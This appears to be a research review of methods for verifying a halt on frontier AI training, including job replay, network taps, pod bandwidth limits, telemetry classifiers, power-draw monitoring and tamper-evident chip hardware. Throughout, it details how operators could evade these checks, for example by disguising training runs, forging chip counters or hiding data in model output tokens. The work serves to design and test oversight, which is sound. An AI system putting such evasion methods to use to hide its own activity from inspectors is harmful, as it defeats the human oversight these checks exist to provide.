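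Other papers accept less than an exact match. *OVIG* (2026) describes exact replay as difficult to deploy in training software built for speed, and instead checks that recomputed gradients fall within a measured margin of error. *ReplayAudit* (2026) repeats selected stretches of a fine-tuning job, guided by sealed records of the model's errors and the size of its updates. These checks would be useful under rules that still allow smaller training runs. Under a complete training halt, nearly all lawful work would be inference, which inspectors can already repeat exactly if the operator keeps the right records.

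### Monitoring the network

Re-running shows whether the declared jobs are genuine, but it can't reveal a job that the operator left out. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues propose using the traffic that enters and leaves a data centre to find omitted jobs. Devices on every outside cable would hash the data and send only the hashes to the verifier. The verifier could later pick some hashes at random and require the operator to produce the original data and the declared job it came from. Data that matched no declared job would be evidence of secret work.

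The operator could try to hide messages in the timing of its traffic or in unused parts of each packet. The proposed device would send packets on a fixed schedule and overwrite the unused parts with random values that neither side controls. The device is only a design so far, but the team thinks a few engineers could build a demonstration within months.

A more serious leak is through the model's own answers. If inspectors tolerate small numerical differences, the operator can hide about a tenth of a bit in each token by influencing which words the model picks. With 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that could smuggle out 40 million bits a second, enough to transmit a one-terabyte model in under three days. Re-running the computation exactly would close most of this channel.

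The device also does not prevent a secret run. Cankaya and colleagues aim only to keep the run's results from leaving the site. An operator could train a model during the halt and store it there, sending nothing suspicious until the halt ended.

Taps on the connections between chips inside the data centre could detect the run itself. But according to Baker and colleagues, a single tap might collect a terabyte of data in ten seconds or less, so inspectors could keep only samples. Nobody has yet worked out how to confirm from these samples that the chips ran the declared program and nothing else.

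### Limits on bandwidth between groups of chips

A simpler approach, which MIRI's draft treaty would also allow, is to give each group of chips, or pod, only a slow connection to everything outside it, making large training runs impractical. Scher and Thiergart suggest pods of perhaps 128 chips. Inspectors could check the cables and install cameras without seeing any code, and the chips wouldn't need replacing. Scher and Thiergart think this might be one of the most effective methods if governments needed to verify a halt soon.

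Limiting how fast a pod can send data would hinder training across pods but not deployment, because text is tiny compared with gradients. If each chip in a pod writes 2,000 tokens a second, the whole pod produces about one megabyte of plain text a second. A limit of 50 megabytes a second would leave plenty of room for the text and its formatting. The gradients for a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, come to two terabytes. At 50 megabytes a second, a pod would need 11 hours to send them once, and 10,000 updates would take more than 12 years.

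The limit would be less useful against training methods that require less communication. If pods needed to exchange only a tenth as much data, and only once every 100 updates, the 12 years of communication would shrink to less than five days. It is uncertain whether a frontier model would still train well under those conditions, but Scher and Thiergart count progress in this kind of training among the main difficulties for verification.

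A pod can also train a model by itself. At 40% utilisation, 128 H100s would take 63 years to reach 10^26 FLOP, but only about seven and a half months to reach 10^24. They would pass MIRI's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in just over three weeks. Smaller pods would take longer, but they would make it harder to serve the largest models.

Reinforcement learning is a particular problem because much of the work consists of writing text. Many pods could write attempts at problems and send them to one pod that calculates the updates, without exceeding a limit designed for text. Sending the new weights back would take about 11 hours for a trillion-weight model, but training could continue in the meantime, with the other pods using slightly outdated weights. To prevent this, inspectors would have to restrict what enters each pod as well as what leaves it, or check that no pod receives new weights.

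The restrictions would also affect lawful customers. Images and video need far more bandwidth than text, so a limit tight enough to hinder training might rule out services that produce them. A government would have to either give up those services during a halt or allow faster connections at some sites and check their records more closely.

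## Telling training from inference by chip telemetry

Inspectors would have fewer records to check if readings from the chips showed which chips were training. Operators already collect these readings, called telemetry, to spot overheating, faults and idle hardware. The readings contain no code, customer data or model weights, so an operator has less reason to withhold them than to withhold the material an inspector needs to re-run a job.

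### What a chip reports about itself

Nvidia's management software gives nine basic readings for each chip: how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, the clock speeds of the processor and the memory, and the amounts of data the chip sends to and receives from its host computer. A program on the host can read all nine once a second without noticeably slowing the chip.

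In training, a chip repeats the same step thousands of times, so several of its telemetry readings tend to rise and fall in a regular rhythm. In inference, they depend more on when requests arrive and how long the answers are. Training also uses about three times as much energy as running the model on the same number of tokens, because it adds a backward pass. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, argue that no disguise can remove this extra energy use, because an operator can only spread it out or do less training. That limits how much training an operator can hide on a chip. But a chip that trains slowly may still draw no more power than one that serves customers at full speed.

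Average chip readings don't separate training from inference well. Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 non-training configurations on an H100 and measured the ratio of operations to data moved to and from memory. In 101 of them, about 35%, the ratio fell within the range for training. Some of the closest matches came from prefill, when a model processes a user's prompt. A classifier therefore has to use how the readings change over time.

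### An experiment with 1,404 runs

Earlier classifiers had recognised AI training with about 95% accuracy, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, but nobody had systematically tested them against operators trying to hide their training. Rahman of MIRI and Tajdari of the University of Virginia set out to do that. MIRI's draft treaty would need a classifier of this kind.

The researchers recorded 1,404 runs, totalling about 117 chip-hours, on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop chip to the B200 used in data centres. Of these runs, 867 trained a model, 352 ran an already trained one, and 185 did other work such as rendering, scientific simulation or cryptocurrency mining. In 421 of the training runs, they tried to disguise the training as something else.

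They divided the recordings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 features of each, such as the average power, how much it varied and how regularly it repeated. They then classified the windows with a random forest, a collection of 400 decision trees built from different random samples of the data. Each tree sorts a window by applying a series of yes-or-no tests to its features. The researchers combined the trees' results into an estimated probability that the chip was training.

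The runs were split into five groups, and the classifier was tested on each group after training on the other four. It labelled 98.2% of windows correctly, missing 1.1% of the windows of AI training and mistaking 3.06% of the others for training. Five-second windows worked almost as well. The classifier was also at least 99.4% accurate on each chip model when it had been trained only on the other eight.

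These results are impressive for such basic readings, but the experiments never used more than eight chips at once. The largest model Rahman and Tajdari trained had 70 billion weights, far fewer than many frontier models. They also note that they didn't test services answering many users at the same time, which is what most chips would lawfully be doing during a training halt.

### Disguises the classifier had not seen

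An operator who wanted to hide a training run would probably invent a new disguise, so a classifier's accuracy on familiar disguises isn't enough. Rahman and Tajdari therefore ran five rounds in which they devised disguises aimed at the classifier's weaknesses, then retrained it on the results. By the end they had 20 families of disguise.

For each family, they also trained a version of the classifier only on ordinary work and disguises from the other families, then tested whether it could recognise the family left out.

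| Round | Detected by a classifier trained on no disguises | Detected by a classifier trained on other disguises |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | 0–91% | 80–100% |
| 3 | 52–60% | 87–100% |
| 4, on one chip | 19–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, on several chips | 72–100% | over 99% |
| 5, with knowledge of the classifier | Not tested | 43–87% |

The classifier detected a disguise every time once it had been trained on examples of it. Training on other disguises also helped a lot. On families that were not in its training data, its accuracy averaged 95.2% without the last round and 92.2% with it.

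In the last round, the researchers designed disguises after studying how the previous classifier worked, and that classifier missed up to 94% of the disguised training. After retraining, the classifier detected an average of 87% of the training in one family of disguises it hadn't seen and 43% in the other. Even 43% is more useful than it sounds, because guessing at random would catch half the training chips only by also flagging half the chips running inference.

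Rahman and Tajdari call this a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer stealing the regulator's classifier. Under a treaty between rival states, an attempt to steal the classifier seems quite likely. The researchers published their own classifier so that others could try to defeat it. That should help them improve it, but a regulator would need to keep its final version secret.

The strong results on several chips are encouraging because a large training run needs many chips working together. Disguising a run also slows it down, and Rahman and Tajdari think this would make disguise uneconomic at frontier scale. But whether the slowdown is prohibitive depends on the compute limit. 5,000 H100-equivalents running at half their top speed would reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in 4.7 days. If a disguise slowed them tenfold, to 5% of their top speed, they would still reach it in about seven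 weeks. At that pace, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take nearly 13 years.

### Three thousand false alarms

Even a false-positive rate of 3.06% would produce many false flags at a large site. If 100,000 chips were all doing honest inference, the classifier would flag about 3,060 of them in each round of readings. With back-to-back 30-second windows, that would come to nearly nine million false flags a day.

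How much a flag means depends on how common secret training is. The table assumes that the operator hasn't disguised the training, so the classifier catches 98.9% of it:

| Chips secretly training, out of 100,000 | Training chips flagged | Honest chips flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3,060 | 0% |
| 100 | 99 | 3,057 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 989 | 3,029 | 25% |
| 5,000 | 4,945 | 2,907 | 63% |

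About 1,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in a month. Even during a run of that size, three in four flags would be false positives.

The run would raise the total number of flags from 3,060 to about 4,018, but inspectors would need to know the site's normal false-positive rate very precisely to detect the run from that increase. A change in customers' requests that raised this rate from 3% to 4% would alone add about 1,000 flags.

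Repeated readings help much more, at least if the errors are independent. The chance of the classifier wrongly flagging the same chip three times in a row would be 0.0306³, or about one in 35,000. Among 100,000 chips that aren't training, that would still mean about three false alarms every 90 seconds, or 2,750 a day. Counting flags over an hour, which has 120 windows, would work better. A chip that isn't training would average about four flags an hour. A chip whose training was disguised in the hardest way to detect would average about 52, if the classifier caught 43% of its windows. Inspectors who investigated only chips with at least 20 flags would catch practically all the hidden training and almost never trouble an honest operator.

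Real errors are unlikely to be independent. The classifier makes mistakes because some legitimate work resembles training, and that work may continue all day. Suppose 3,060 of the 100,000 chips spend their time processing long documents, and the classifier mistakes this for training every time. After an hour, the same 3,060 chips would have 120 flags each, so repeated readings wouldn't have removed any false alarms. The classifier may likewise keep missing disguised training that it missed once. The measured rate of 3.06% combines windows from many kinds of work, so inspectors can't use it to work out how much repetition would help at a particular site.

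Correlated errors can also make false alarms easier to clear. If all 3,060 chips run the same service, inspectors could check that service once and train the classifier to recognise it. Scher and Thiergart think a determined state would probably make classification from readings like these difficult. They think temporary access to an operator's code might make it feasible, because inspectors could then collect correctly labelled examples at the site. Inspectors would have to repeat this when the software changed, and make sure that the operator wasn't running something else on chips assigned to a cleared service.

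Inspectors can also choose how much evidence they require. Since the classifier gives a probability, they could flag every chip above 30%, or only those above 90%. A low cutoff would suit a regulator who could easily re-run jobs from the flagged chips, but a higher one would make more sense if each flag meant a dispute between two governments.

During reinforcement learning, some chips only generate the model's attempts at tasks. That work is inference, so even a perfect classifier would not flag those chips as training. To detect the training run, it would have to find the chips that calculate the updates to the model, and there might be far fewer of those.

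### The operator controls the software

All of these figures depend on the readings being true. A cloud company can reasonably assume that they are, because its customers normally can't change the software that collects them. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier might already help such a company detect customers who are hiding training.

Under a training halt, the company being inspected would own the chips and control the host computer, the software that reads the chips and the connection that carries the results to inspectors. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) reports that someone with full control of the host can reset, forge or suppress a chip's counters. An operator who forged the readings would not need to disguise the training itself. Even the H100 has no built-in log that its owner can't alter.

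Inspectors could compare the chip's readings with their own measurements. In 49 tests on a desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari found that during ordinary work, power at the wall socket closely followed the power that the chip reported. Some disguises made the rest of the computer work harder, which showed up at the socket but not in the chip's readings. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a probe outside the chip, which can measure the current without relying on the operator's software.

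### Hardware that protects the readings

Rahman and Tajdari list three protections that their method needs if the operator may cheat:

- The monitoring program must read the counters through a route that the operator can't alter.
- The chip must sign the readings with a key built into the hardware, and the signature must prove that they are new.
- The computer must check that the monitoring program and its classifier are genuine before running them.

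Nvidia already sells some of the components. In December 2025 it described an optional monitoring service, now called Fleet Intelligence, that customers can install to collect power, temperature and utilisation data from chips in many data centres. On the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, the service also uses digital signatures to confirm that the hardware is authentic and its configuration is unaltered. Older Hopper chips, such as the H100, support the monitoring but not these signed checks.

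A signed check of this kind doesn't prove that the utilisation readings are true. Nvidia says that the signatures cover measurements of the chip's configuration, and that a program on the operator's host computer collects and sends the telemetry. Nvidia has published the program's code, so anyone can see what it is meant to do, but an inspector would still need to know that the operator was running that version and hadn't changed its results.

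On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced stricter export-compliance programmes. Cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips will have to use the Fleet Intelligence service, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*. The service covered more than 100,000 chips at the time, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips counted in *How to Catch a GPU*. The requirement is meant to prove which chips a company has and where they are, not whether they are being used for training.

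Congress is also focusing on location. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a House committee's version of the bill, which would require exported chips to have a way of showing whether someone had illegally diverted them. Periodic visits by auditors could satisfy that requirement. The bill would help inspectors track chips, but they would still need another way to tell what the chips were doing.

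#### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a more ambitious design, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee or flexHEG. A second processor, called the guarantee processor, would sit between the AI chip and everything outside it, with access to all the data and instructions going in and out. It could then report on the chip's work or block work that broke an agreed rule.

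Both processors and their memory would sit inside a tamper-proof enclosure. If someone tried to open it, sensors would trigger deletion of the secret key the chip uses to sign its reports. The chip could then no longer produce a valid report, so inspectors would know something was wrong. The enclosure could also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses in the chip.

A flexHEG could make the classifier less important. It could count operations or compare the contents of the chip's memory with the declared job, so inspectors would no longer have to guess from power and temperature. But the guarantee processor would need trustworthy measurements from the AI chip, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) also calls for a reliable clock and a secure source of random numbers. Passing all the chip's data through the guarantee processor might slow the chip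 down, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says that published work has not yet settled by how much.

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. As of April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still classed flexHEGs and built-in counting of operations as needing research and development. It cites estimates that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop built-in counting, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had it. A government that ordered a halt in 2027 couldn't count on this hardware being in place.

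Current security features are a weaker substitute. Nvidia's confidential computing can keep code and data secret from the host computer's owner, but Monfared and colleagues cite researchers who have broken such protections cheaply. Nvidia doesn't promise that the system will resist advanced physical attacks, which an inspector would worry about if a hostile government owned the building.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that the hardware needs to reveal tampering, like the seals used in nuclear inspections, even if it can't prevent it. Inspectors could then require the operator to switch off any chip whose reports stopped or failed a check. Revealing tampering would be easier than preventing it, but the hardware would still have to make tampering difficult for the country that owned it to hide.

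### Timing chips that nobody trusts

Monfared and colleagues tried a different approach for chips whose reports an inspector can't trust. The inspector sends the chip a calculation, checks the answer and measures how long the chip takes. If the chip is busy with other work, the answer should arrive late.

Researchers tried three kinds of calculation, each of which put a different load on the chip: searching for a number with a particular property, performing steps that have to happen in order, and multiplying large matrices. Running language models at the same time slowed the answers, and larger models generally slowed them more. But to watch a chip continuously, the inspector has to keep giving it calculations, which uses electricity and leaves less computing power for customers.

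A fourth test checks the chip's memory. The inspector fills 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data and tells the operator to leave it there. At unpredictable times, the inspector sends a new random number that the chip must combine with the stored data to calculate an answer. If the operator has moved the data to the host computer's slower memory to make room, the answer takes more than 350 milliseconds longer, a delay the inspector can measure over a network.

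This test used little extra electricity and hardly slowed the language models running on the chip. It also detected a model with 72 billion weights that was too big to share the memory with the stored data. But the test reserves three-quarters of the 80 gigabytes of memory on most H100s, and a company serving large models couldn't give up that much on every chip.

Monfared and colleagues did not calculate false-positive or false-negative rates, and they describe the measurements as indicators of use, not proof. The competing work in their experiments was inference, so the tests can help show that a chip is busy or its memory is full, but they don't establish whether it is training. The tests would be most useful for chips that an operator claims are idle, because any substantial work on those chips would be suspicious.

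## Telling training from inference by power draw

A verifier that can't trust a chip's own telemetry can clamp its own meter around a power cable. Off-chip sensors like this record much less than the telemetry does, often only a single number that varies over time. But the operator can't forge the reading and can alter it only by changing what the chips do.

Verifiers might want to use power readings to tell whether any chips are training and to measure how much computing they have done. Researchers have had much more success with the first. Success also depends on where the meter is. A probe beside one chip can track very fast changes in that chip's work, while a meter on the site's power supply covers every chip but measures only their combined draw, which obscures changes in individual chips.

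### A probe on one chip

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured from the closest position. They clamped a coil around the cables feeding an Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100, to sense the magnetic field that the current produces. They sampled the coil's signal ten million times a second for five seconds at a time.

The researchers made 930 recordings of ordinary work, using 17 language models with between 4 and 21 billion weights. The chip was training one of the models in 510 recordings and running one in 170. In the other 250, it was idle or doing other work, such as sorting numbers. A classifier first decided whether the chip was doing AI work, then whether that work was training or inference. On models it hadn't seen, it sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy.

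The clearest sign of training was the optimiser update, when the chip changes the model's weights. During the update, the chip mostly waits for its memory, so its power draw dips and fluctuates more slowly than in the rest of the training step, and inference produces no such dip.

Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 more recordings in which they disguised training as inference in four ways. They tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It detected at least 99% of the recordings for three of the disguises, but only 48–88% for the fourth, a form of fine-tuning that changes few of the weights. Adding a rule based on the dip in power during the optimiser update raised this to at least 98%. They had set the rule's cutoff so that it added no false alarms on their existing recordings, which probably makes the rule look slightly better than it is. The disguises slowed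 training by 28–69% on the four models whose speed they measured.

These results are better than those Rahman and Tajdari got from chip telemetry against their hardest disguise, where detection fell to 43%. But the two experiments used different chips and disguises, and Gargiulo and Kulp tested only one chip. Their inference recordings also left out decode, the phase in which a model writes its answer, which is a large part of serving a chatbot. They also made sure that every training recording contained at least one complete update. A frontier run might take ten seconds per step, so a five-second recording would often miss the update.

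Kimpson retrained the classifiers on the published recordings and tested them on new ones from another H200 experiment. The version trained on disguised workloads caught all three hidden training runs, but it also labelled every window of honest prompt processing as training. The version trained without them mislabelled only 2.4% of the prompt processing but missed one hidden run completely. Kimpson's equipment differed somewhat, and the retrained classifiers didn't quite reproduce the original accuracy, so this isn't a clean test of the method. But it suggests that a classifier built in one laboratory could fail in another data centre, and that a verifier might not know whether to expect missed training or false alarms.

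A fast probe could also expose details of the operator's model, a risk that slow telemetry mostly avoids. Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments in which attackers recovered a model's design and weights from chips' physical emissions, so an operator would have good reason to object to a fast probe. A slower probe might reveal less, and accuracy fell only from 97% to about 95% when the researchers kept one sample in 256.

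### Comparing the current with declared work

A verifier doesn't need to know what training looks like if the operator has to declare everything its chips do. Inspectors can record the current the chips draw while doing the declared work, then look for anything that doesn't match. Kimpson calls this a signature check and tested it on 23.4 hours of current readings from one H200.

The declared work was generating text, processing prompts and sitting idle. A program learned from recordings of these three activities, then scored each later five-second window by how unusual it was. Separate recordings of declared work set the score above which a window counted as suspicious. Since one suspicious window might mean nothing, the monitor raised an alarm only when three out of five consecutive windows were suspicious.

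On the test day, Kimpson hid episodes of training lasting from about five seconds to four minutes among ordinary inference. The monitor found all 188 episodes that the recordings captured in full, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, although it had never learned from an example of training. An alarm was already on at the start of 47 of those episodes, so the perfect score is slightly weaker evidence that the monitor can detect training.

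The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. This rate is weak evidence, because it is based on one alarm and the chip was idle for all but 29 minutes of that time. A useful estimate would need weeks of recordings from chips serving real customers.

An alarm means only that the chip did something the operator hadn't declared. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time that the chip was doing undeclared work unrelated to AI. It also flagged a run that calculated updates and discarded them, which left the model unchanged. Inspectors would have to treat an alarm as a reason to ask questions, as nuclear inspectors do when a measurement looks wrong.

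#### When the monitor goes quiet

The check depends on the reference, the recordings of declared work that the verifier collects at the start. Kimpson tested several faulty references and found that they failed in two ways.

Some failures were obvious. When the reference contained only text generation, the monitor signalled an alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip sat idle. The verifier would soon realise something was wrong and record the missing work.

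Other failures were silent. In one test, the program still learned only from text generation, but the recordings used to set the alarm level also included idle time. The program rated idle time as so unusual that the alarm level rose above the level of the hidden training. The monitor missed all 188 episodes of hidden training and raised no alarms on declared work, so it would have appeared to work perfectly. The same thing can happen if the operator corrupts the reference by training while the verifier is recording it.

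Inspectors therefore have to watch the chips while the reference is being made, and test the monitor afterwards. The simplest test is to run some training openly and see whether the monitor flags it. Kimpson's working monitor flagged 100% of such training, and the silent one flagged only 0.17%. But some corrupted references would pass this test, because with them the monitor still flagged ordinary training but missed a hidden run that looked more like inference. The test run therefore has to resemble the kind of hidden training the inspectors are worried about.

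The reference also has to cover several days. A reference that Kimpson made from about four minutes of a single run flagged 29% of honest text generation on other days. A company that serves dozens of models would have to record each one, and probably do so again after a software update. A training halt would help because there would be no new large models to record.

These results all come from one chip running a model with 168 million weights, thousands of times smaller than a trillion-weight model. Kimpson didn't test one probe on several chips, or an operator who kept adjusting a disguise to evade the monitor. Covering every chip at a large site might also take a very large number of probes, which is the main reason to measure the site as a whole instead.

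### The rhythm of a large training run

Because the chips in a large training run go through each step in sync, the whole site's power demand rises while they calculate and falls while they combine their gradients. Power demand during inference is less regular, since separate groups of chips answer different requests.

*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) estimates that 100,000 H100s training together could make a site's demand swing by about 67 megawatts. Grid engineers worry about swings that large and have studied them for reasons unrelated to AI treaties. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) describes several forms, including long square waves and brief dips while chips synchronise.

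Dominion, a utility that serves Northern Virginia's data centres, has already recorded something similar on its grid. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) describes a year of the utility's measurements. Dominion's engineers noticed power rising and falling about 0.4 times a second and at first suspected that the grid was unstable, but further analysis traced the pattern to the data centres' workload. A workload's rhythm can therefore be detected on the grid, but the engineers needed a long record to identify its source.

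Much of the detail in a single chip's power draw is lost before it reaches the site meter. Cheerla and Yogarathnam note that a chip can change its power within microseconds, but power supplies limit site-level changes to timescales of roughly 50 milliseconds. Anyone using a site meter therefore has to look for the slow rhythm of the training steps, because the meter misses the faster changes that a probe beside a chip picks up.

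### Detecting the rhythm at the site meter

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a test for that rhythm. The test was tried only on simulated power traces, because companies keep recordings from real sites private. The model of training power came from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025), which based it on published measurements of chips and data centres. In the model, training steps repeat between 0.5 and 1.5 times a second, and power drops by about 30% while the chips synchronise.

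A real rhythm drifts, since every step has to wait for the slowest chip and chips slow down when they overheat or develop faults. The test allows for this by dividing five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. For each frame, it calculates how much the power varies at each frequency and how far each frequency stands out from the rest. It then searches for the path through the frames that gives the highest score:

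score = (total prominence along the path − penalty for changes of frequency) ÷ number of frames

Training should produce a prominent frequency that changes slowly, so a path can follow it with little penalty. During inference, the strongest frequency jumps at random, so no path scores well. Sonar operators and astronomers looking for gravitational waves have used the same technique to find faint tones that drift in frequency.

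The simulated site had one large job using 90% of its computing power, with a few small training and fine-tuning jobs in the background. The test used five minutes of power readings to classify the large job as training or inference. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A simpler test based on a fixed frequency detected 98% when the rhythm in the power draw was steady, but only 23% after it had drifted moderately.

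A fairly modest meter could be enough, provided it takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Instruments already on site may be too slow. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026), for example, describes a control system that records power once a second.

#### Runs that the operator tries to hide

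Kimpson and colleagues also simulated eight ways of disguising training, at 46 settings in all. In 43 of them, the test still detected at least 95% of the training. One disguise hid training much better than the others, so they simulated 200 day-long runs of each of its two strongest versions. They combined the results from successive five-minute windows and set the false-alarm rate at 0.1% per run.

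| Training run | Detected in five minutes | Detected within a day | Extra computing to train an equally good model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisguised | At least 96% | Not measured | None |
| Costlier disguise | 45% | 100%, all within six hours | 267% |
| Cheaper disguise | 27% | 87% | 93% |

The disguise that required less extra computing was also more effective. It escaped detection for a full day in 13% of runs, and in most of those, watching longer wouldn't have helped. The estimates of extra computing come from experiments with a tiny model of 30 million weights, and nobody knows whether they would hold for a frontier model. When the researchers tuned the training settings to suit the more effective disguise, the extra computing it required fell from 93% to 81%.

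As with disguises aimed at telemetry, the extra computing would do little to deter a small run. With 93% more computing, the 5,000 chips that could reach MIRI's limit in 4.7 days would need nine days, a delay that a determined government could easily accept. Almost doubling the computing would matter much more for a run that normally occupies 100,000 chips for three months.

A site meter produces far fewer false alarms than 100,000 separate classifiers. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the day-long test raised three false alarms. At that rate, inspectors would investigate each site without cause about once every two years.

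#### What the simulations leave out

The main weakness of these results is that every trace was simulated. The training simulation is based on published measurements, but the researchers had to design the inference simulation themselves and haven't checked it against a real service. If real inference were more rhythmic than they assumed, the false-alarm rate would be higher.

Models like these may be unreliable. Cheerla and Yogarathnam reviewed 160 documents on how data centres behave as electrical loads, and found only two that compared a standard model with measured events at data centres. Both found that the model's default settings didn't match the measurements. Those models predict how a site responds to a grid fault, which is a different problem from recognising training, but the review shows how rarely anyone has been able to check models of data centre loads against measurements.

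Power draw can also swing more slowly in real training than in the simulated training. The test searches for rhythms between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second, whereas *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* reports measured swings that repeat from once a second to once every tens of seconds. The verifier could also search lower frequencies, but would need longer frames. None of these power studies tested reinforcement learning, in which the chips may spend most of each step generating attempts at problems.

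The simulation also did not include a small training run at a site that mostly does inference. The main run always used at least 20% of the site's power, and the rest went to smaller training jobs. A rough calculation suggests that smaller shares might still be visible. Suppose 95,000 chips answer users in 950 independent groups of 100, and each group's power fluctuates by 40% of its maximum, as in the model. Many of these fluctuations cancel out, leaving a total fluctuation about equal to the full power of 1,200 chips. If the other 5,000 chips train in step and their power falls by 30% at each synchronisation, they produce a swing equal to the full power of 1,500 chips, concentrated near one frequency. However, customers' requests might make many groups busy at the same moment, and then less of the fluctuation would cancel out.

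A rhythm in power draw doesn't prove that a site is training, either. Kimpson and colleagues found that an A100, an older Nvidia chip, produced a rhythm of 0.31–0.45 cycles a second just by managing its own power. Legitimate inference might produce one too, such as when a company processes a large batch of documents overnight. The researchers suggest keeping a list of known rhythms for each site, though an operator who knew the list could try to exploit it.

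### Grid rules that weaken the signal

Grid operators want to eliminate the same swings a verifier wants to measure. Southern Company, an American utility, limits them to 10 megawatts at any frequency between 0.1 and 5 cycles a second, according to Cheerla and Yogarathnam. This range includes all the frequencies the site-level test searches. By the estimate for 100,000 H100s, the main component of the swing would be about 25 megawatts, so a company training at that scale would have to reduce it to meet this limit.

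A swing of just under 10 megawatts would satisfy the utility and might still be easy to detect. But the engineers of the 100-megawatt cluster report that they removed the training pulses completely, and Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026) describe in *EasyRider* equipment they built to smooth power at each rack. A flat reading at the site's entrance would then not show whether the company was training, and the company would have a good reason for smoothing its power.

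Verifiers could move their meters to the chips' side of the smoothing equipment. If the equipment is inside the racks, they would need a meter in every rack instead of one for the site, and inspectors would need access to the server halls. Verifiers would also have to agree on this before construction, or pay to install the meters later. A government planning a training halt therefore has some reason to involve its electricity regulator early.

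### How much computing a reading leaves open

Even the amount of computing that took place is hard to infer from power draw. A meter measures total energy accurately, but converting that total into a number of operations requires knowing the energy per operation, which varies widely. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports a range of 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation on an A100, a 25-fold difference. Most of the difference came from the number format, since a 32-bit calculation needs much more energy than an 8-bit one, but the values being multiplied also mattered.

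Even if inspectors have confirmed that the declared work used a 16-bit format, each operation could use anywhere from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. An operator who honestly declares 100 trillion operations might therefore use between 110 and 219 joules, not counting the chip's idle power. If the meter shows 219 joules, the declared work may have used all of it, or it may have used only 110, with the other 109 going to undeclared work.

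The researchers express this uncertainty as a number called β:

β = most hidden operations that the reading can't rule out ÷ most operations the chip could do in the same period

The bottom of the fraction assumes the declared number format and the chip's top speed. Hidden work has to fit within both the unexplained energy and the unused time, so β is the smaller of two limits:

energy limit = [h × (r_high − r_low) + s] ÷ r_hidden

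time limit = (1 − h) × γ

Here h is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses. The terms r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest energy per declared operation, and r_hidden is the lowest energy per hidden operation. The term s is the uncertainty about the chip's idle power, divided by the number of operations the chip could have done, and γ is how much faster the chip can run in the hidden work's number format than in the declared one.

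For the A100, r_high − r_low is 1.09 picojoules, s is about 0.13, r_hidden is 0.51 and γ is 2. If the declared work uses 42% of the chip's capacity, both limits come to about 1.16. This is the worst case, because less declared work leaves less unexplained energy, and more leaves less free time. A β of 1.16 means the reading can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of everything the chip could have done in the declared format. The figure can exceed 100% because the chip performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

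The figure of 1.16 is a cautious upper limit that assumes everything favours the operator at once. To test how much an operator could hide in practice, the researchers compared pairs of runs that used the same total energy. In each pair, one run did only the declared work, while the other also did extra work equal to up to 41% of the chip's capacity. The true worst case is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16. Anywhere in that range, an energy reading alone is a poor measure of computing.

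#### Narrowing the range

Other evidence can narrow the range considerably. The table adds one condition at a time, and its last column applies each β to the example site with one million H100-equivalents over 30 days:

| What the verifier can rely on | Worst-case β | Operations left open at the example site |
|---|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 | 3.0 × 10^27 |
| Also its energy cost, from re-running it at a known clock speed | 0.34 | 8.7 × 10^26 |
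| Also that hidden work costs at least as much as real language-model work | 0.071 | 1.8 × 10^26 |
| Also that the chips were in use throughout, which narrows the range of idle power | 0.059 | 1.5 × 10^26 |

The last column is only an illustration. Kimpson and colleagues measured single A100s, whose figures may not apply to H100s, and they don't give a version of β for many chips. They also read the energy from the chip's own counter. A meter on a site's supply would include cooling and losses in the power equipment, adding to the uncertainty.

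The biggest improvement comes from re-running the declared work, a check that compute accounting already needs. But re-running helps only if inspectors know the chip's clock speed, because the chip's voltage, and so its energy per operation, varies with that speed. Without the clock speed, β stays at about 1. An antenna beside the rack might pick up the clock's radio signal, but no verifier can yet do this reliably, so the figure of 0.059 is a target for future instruments.

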